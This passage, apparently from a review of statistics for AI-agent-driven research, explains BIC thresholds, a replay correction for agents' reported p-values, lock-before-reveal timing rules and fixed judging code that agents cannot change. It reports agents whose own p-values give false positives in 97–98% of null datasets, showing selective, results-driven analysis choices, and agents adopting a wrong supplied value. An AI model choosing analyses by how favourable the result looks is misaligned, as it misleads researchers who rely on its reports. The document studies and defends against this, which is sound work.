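Suppose 1,000 independent predictors, none related to the outcome, are candidates for a model with 100 observations. The required BIC lead can also be calculated exactly in this case, which is useful for testing the code. To keep the chance of any false selection at 1%, each predictor's probability of passing can be only 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 0.00001. An estimate that extreme is 4.42 standard errors from zero, so its likelihood-ratio statistic is 19.5. Subtracting the penalty of ln 100 leaves a required lead of 14.9, whereas a threshold of 10 allowed false selections in 12% of datasets.

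| Unrelated candidates | Lead needed, n = 100 | Lead needed, n = 10,000 | Chance of detecting a predictor with an expected z of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −2.6 | 92% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 19% |

A threshold of 10 is stricter than necessary for 20 candidates at n = 100, but it happens to be about right for 1,000 candidates at n = 10,000.

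The simulated threshold is uncertain. With 1,000 null datasets, it is roughly the tenth-highest lead, which would usually fall between about 13.9 and 16.3 in this example. The simulation takes about a million small regressions, which need little computing time. Shuffling the outcomes also preserves the correlations among the predictors, so there is no need to estimate how many candidates are effectively different. If the 1,000 predictors were 50 groups of near-copies, the simulation would give a threshold of about 9.2, whereas the extended BIC would still count all 1,000 predictors.

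The threshold is only as reliable as the null data used to set it. Shuffling destroys the order of a time series, so time series need simulated null data that reproduce their normal dependence. Shuffling also removes every real effect, so it can calibrate the threshold for the first predictor that a stepwise search adds, but not for the second, which needs null data that still contain the first predictor's effect. Alexander and colleagues kept the real redshifts and the correlations in the measurement errors when they simulated their null universe, but did not simulate how the survey selected its supernovae or the uncertainty in the error estimates.

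Null runs can use too many tokens to be practical for an agent, as the token count for repeating that search showed, and even 100 of them would give only a rough estimate of the 1% threshold.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues devised a correction that adjusts the p-value of the one analysis the agent reported. It replays the agent to estimate how strongly the agent's choice depends on the result.

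1. Run the agent on the full data, and save its analysis, its code and its p-value, p.
2. Draw many random subsamples without replacement, often a tenth of the data each, and run the saved code on every one. Sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at most p, and unfavourable ones, where it is larger.
3. Restart the agent with the original prompt on subsamples from each group. After it commits to an analysis, have it compare that analysis with the original to see whether both use the same statistical model and null hypothesis.
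4. Let a₁ be the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent chose the original analysis again, and a₀ the share of unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is

p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

If the agent ignores the results, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value does not change. If it repeats the analysis only when the result looks good, a₀ is zero and the corrected value is 1. The formula follows from Bayes' theorem and the fact that, when there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

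The datasets used in the replays have to look ordinary to the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues avoided the bootstrap because it duplicates rows, and agents can react to that. They also updated the sample sizes in the documentation after agents spent time trying to explain why those sizes didn't match the data.

The central assumption is that selection is stable, meaning that the ratio of a₁ to a₀ on small subsamples does not understate the ratio at the full sample size. This can fail when another effect in the data influences the agent's choice. An effect with an expected z of 3 in the full data has an expected z of only 0.95 in a tenth of the data, so the replays may not show its influence, however many are run. The method also assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and chooses the same analysis reasonably often, that the user writes the prompt without reference to the data,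 and that the data consist of independent units, which rules out a single time series.

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method with GPT-6-Luna at the 5% significance level. A result counts as significant only if the upper confidence limit of the corrected p-value is below 0.05.

| Data | Agent's own p-value | Replay test | Test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
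| Data from three real studies, no true effect | 97% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%, but it missed more of the smaller effects than a test chosen in advance. In 19 of the 99 null trials, no replay chose the original analysis again, so the method had no estimate and reported no significance.

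On real data, a result may or may not stay significant after the correction. For the immigration analysis, Luna chose the original analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030, so the result stayed significant. For the restaurant analysis, it rose from 0.025 to 0.043, but its upper limit was 0.052, so the result no longer counted as significant. That correction took 3,000 replays. Choosing an analysis took an agent up to 157,000 times as long as running the saved code, so the replays take up almost all of the time.

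The method corrects p-values, but its effect on a BIC lead is easy to calculate for nested models that differ by one parameter. The median correction in the null trials multiplied the p-value by 19. With 2,000 observations, a correction of that size would reduce a lead of 10 to about 4.4. Non-nested models have no ordinary p-value to correct.

### Locking the analysis before the data arrive

The replay correction repairs a result after the search, whereas a timing rule prevents the problem by setting the analysis of each batch of data before the agent sees that batch. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) call their version Lock Before Reveal. It is designed for randomised experiments in which an agent writes programs that predict the outcome from each participant's earlier records. Better predictions narrow the confidence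 interval for the treatment effect. Each round has four steps.

1. The agent proposes new programs, using feedback from earlier batches.
2. The software fits the prediction models to earlier data and locks them.
3. The software reveals the next batch and adds it to the estimate using the programs that were already in the analysis. It never revises this contribution.
4. The same batch shows which proposed programs improve the predictions, and those programs join the analysis from the next round onward.

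When the assignment probabilities are known and the analysis depends only on earlier information, randomisation makes the errors of any locked model cancel on average. The estimated effect is then unbiased however the agent searches, and the confidence intervals are valid in large samples.

He and colleagues gave each of eleven language models 240 experiments in which the treatment had no effect. When the models searched on the complete data for ten rounds, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 9.6 to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model. Under the timing rule, the range was 5.4 to 7.9% and the pooled rate was 6.8%, slightly above the intended 5%. The models' first analyses, which involved no search, had a rate of 7.5%, so the search does not explain the remaining excess. When the researchers applied the programs from the timing-rule runs to the complete data and reported the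 most significant result, the rate rose to 8.8 to 12.1%.

The rule also uses data more efficiently than a simple split. Setting aside three of ten batches for the search made the intervals 2 to 7% wider than with no adjustment, while the timing rule made them 13 to 17% narrower. However, the data must arrive, or be kept hidden, in batches, and the first models need earlier randomised data. The guarantee covers only the treatment effect that the researchers chose in advance, so it does not apply if an agent picks its own outcome.

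The marginal likelihood, which BIC approximates, is the product of the probabilities that a model gives to each batch of data after learning from the earlier batches. If an agent proposes a model after the third batch, the software can score that model and its rivals using only the fourth and later batches, so that the evidence excludes the data that led to the proposal.

### Separating the search from the verdict

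Under the timing rule, the agent cannot influence how the current batch is scored. *Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) extends this separation to the final decision in a search for investment factors, which are stock characteristics that predict returns. An agent proposes factors, and code that it cannot change decides which to accept, using only market data from after the proposal.

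The code uses a betting test, which starts with a notional stake of 1 and bets on the candidate's predictions at odds that are fair if the candidate is worthless. The stake on a worthless candidate does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often anyone checks. A Bayes factor can serve as the stake if the null model has no free parameters and the software fixes the alternative before seeing the new data. For a single worthless candidate, the chance that it ever reaches 148, the equivalent of a BIC difference of 10, is at most 0.7%. This limit is not guaranteed for the best of many candidates or for BIC computed on the data that suggested the model.

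Qu and colleagues compared this fixed code with three judging procedures that leaked information to the proposer. When a simple script proposed the factors, the code accepted between one-fifth and one-eleventh as many substandard factors as the other procedures did, and it still accepted fewer with every other proposer. A language model found more good factors than the script, and about as many as an algorithm that favors options that have worked before. In these tests, the number of useful factors found depended on the proposer, while the judge determined how many bad ones were accepted.

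*ASTRA* (White, 2026) describes an astronomy system that always runs a set of physics checks, which the agent cannot skip or override. White notes that this guarantees only that the checks run, and that they may still rest on incomplete assumptions or contain errors. In one test, the task was to determine whether the gravity of 24 filaments of interstellar gas is strong enough to make them collapse. White supplied a reference value that was twice the correct one. General-purpose language-model agents adopted it in all six runs, while ASTRA derived the value from the equations of equilibrium and rejected the error. The evidence is limited to this one task, which the system's developer chose.

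### What strict rules cost in discoveries

All these safeguards miss some real effects, and a researcher who is exploring may reasonably consider a missed discovery worse than a false lead. GPT-6.1 Sol's detection rate, for example, was only 6% under the 5% instruction. Liu instead left the search to the agents and applied a fixed statistical test to their forecasts for 360 withheld months. False positives were at most 5%, but the test detected only 25 to 28% of the weak signals. Withholding the months did not help in the experiment with repeated returns, because the repeats continued into those months.

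But reporting more signals does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Liu considered a forecaster who uses the agent's model when the agent reports success, and the historical average otherwise. With the weak signal present, this strategy explained 0.16 to 0.17% of the variation in future returns for the three commercial agents. The same strategy explained 0.23% with a corrected regression test, even though the test reported fewer signals than two of those agents. When there was no signal, the strategy did worse than the historical average for all four agents.

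A second sample lets the researcher follow a lenient search with a strict test. Suppose one of the 1,000 predictors is real and has an expected z of 4 with 100 observations. With the threshold of 14.9, which limits the chance of a false selection to 1%, the pipeline finds it in 34% of samples. The pipeline can instead pass on the ten best predictors with no threshold, and the researcher can measure only those ten on 100 new observations. Requiring a BIC lead of 6.2 in the new data then limits the chance of a false selection to 1%, and the chance of finding the real predictor rises to about 70%. Measuring all 1,000 predictors again and analysing the 200 observations together would raise it to 89%, but would require 100 times as many new measurements.
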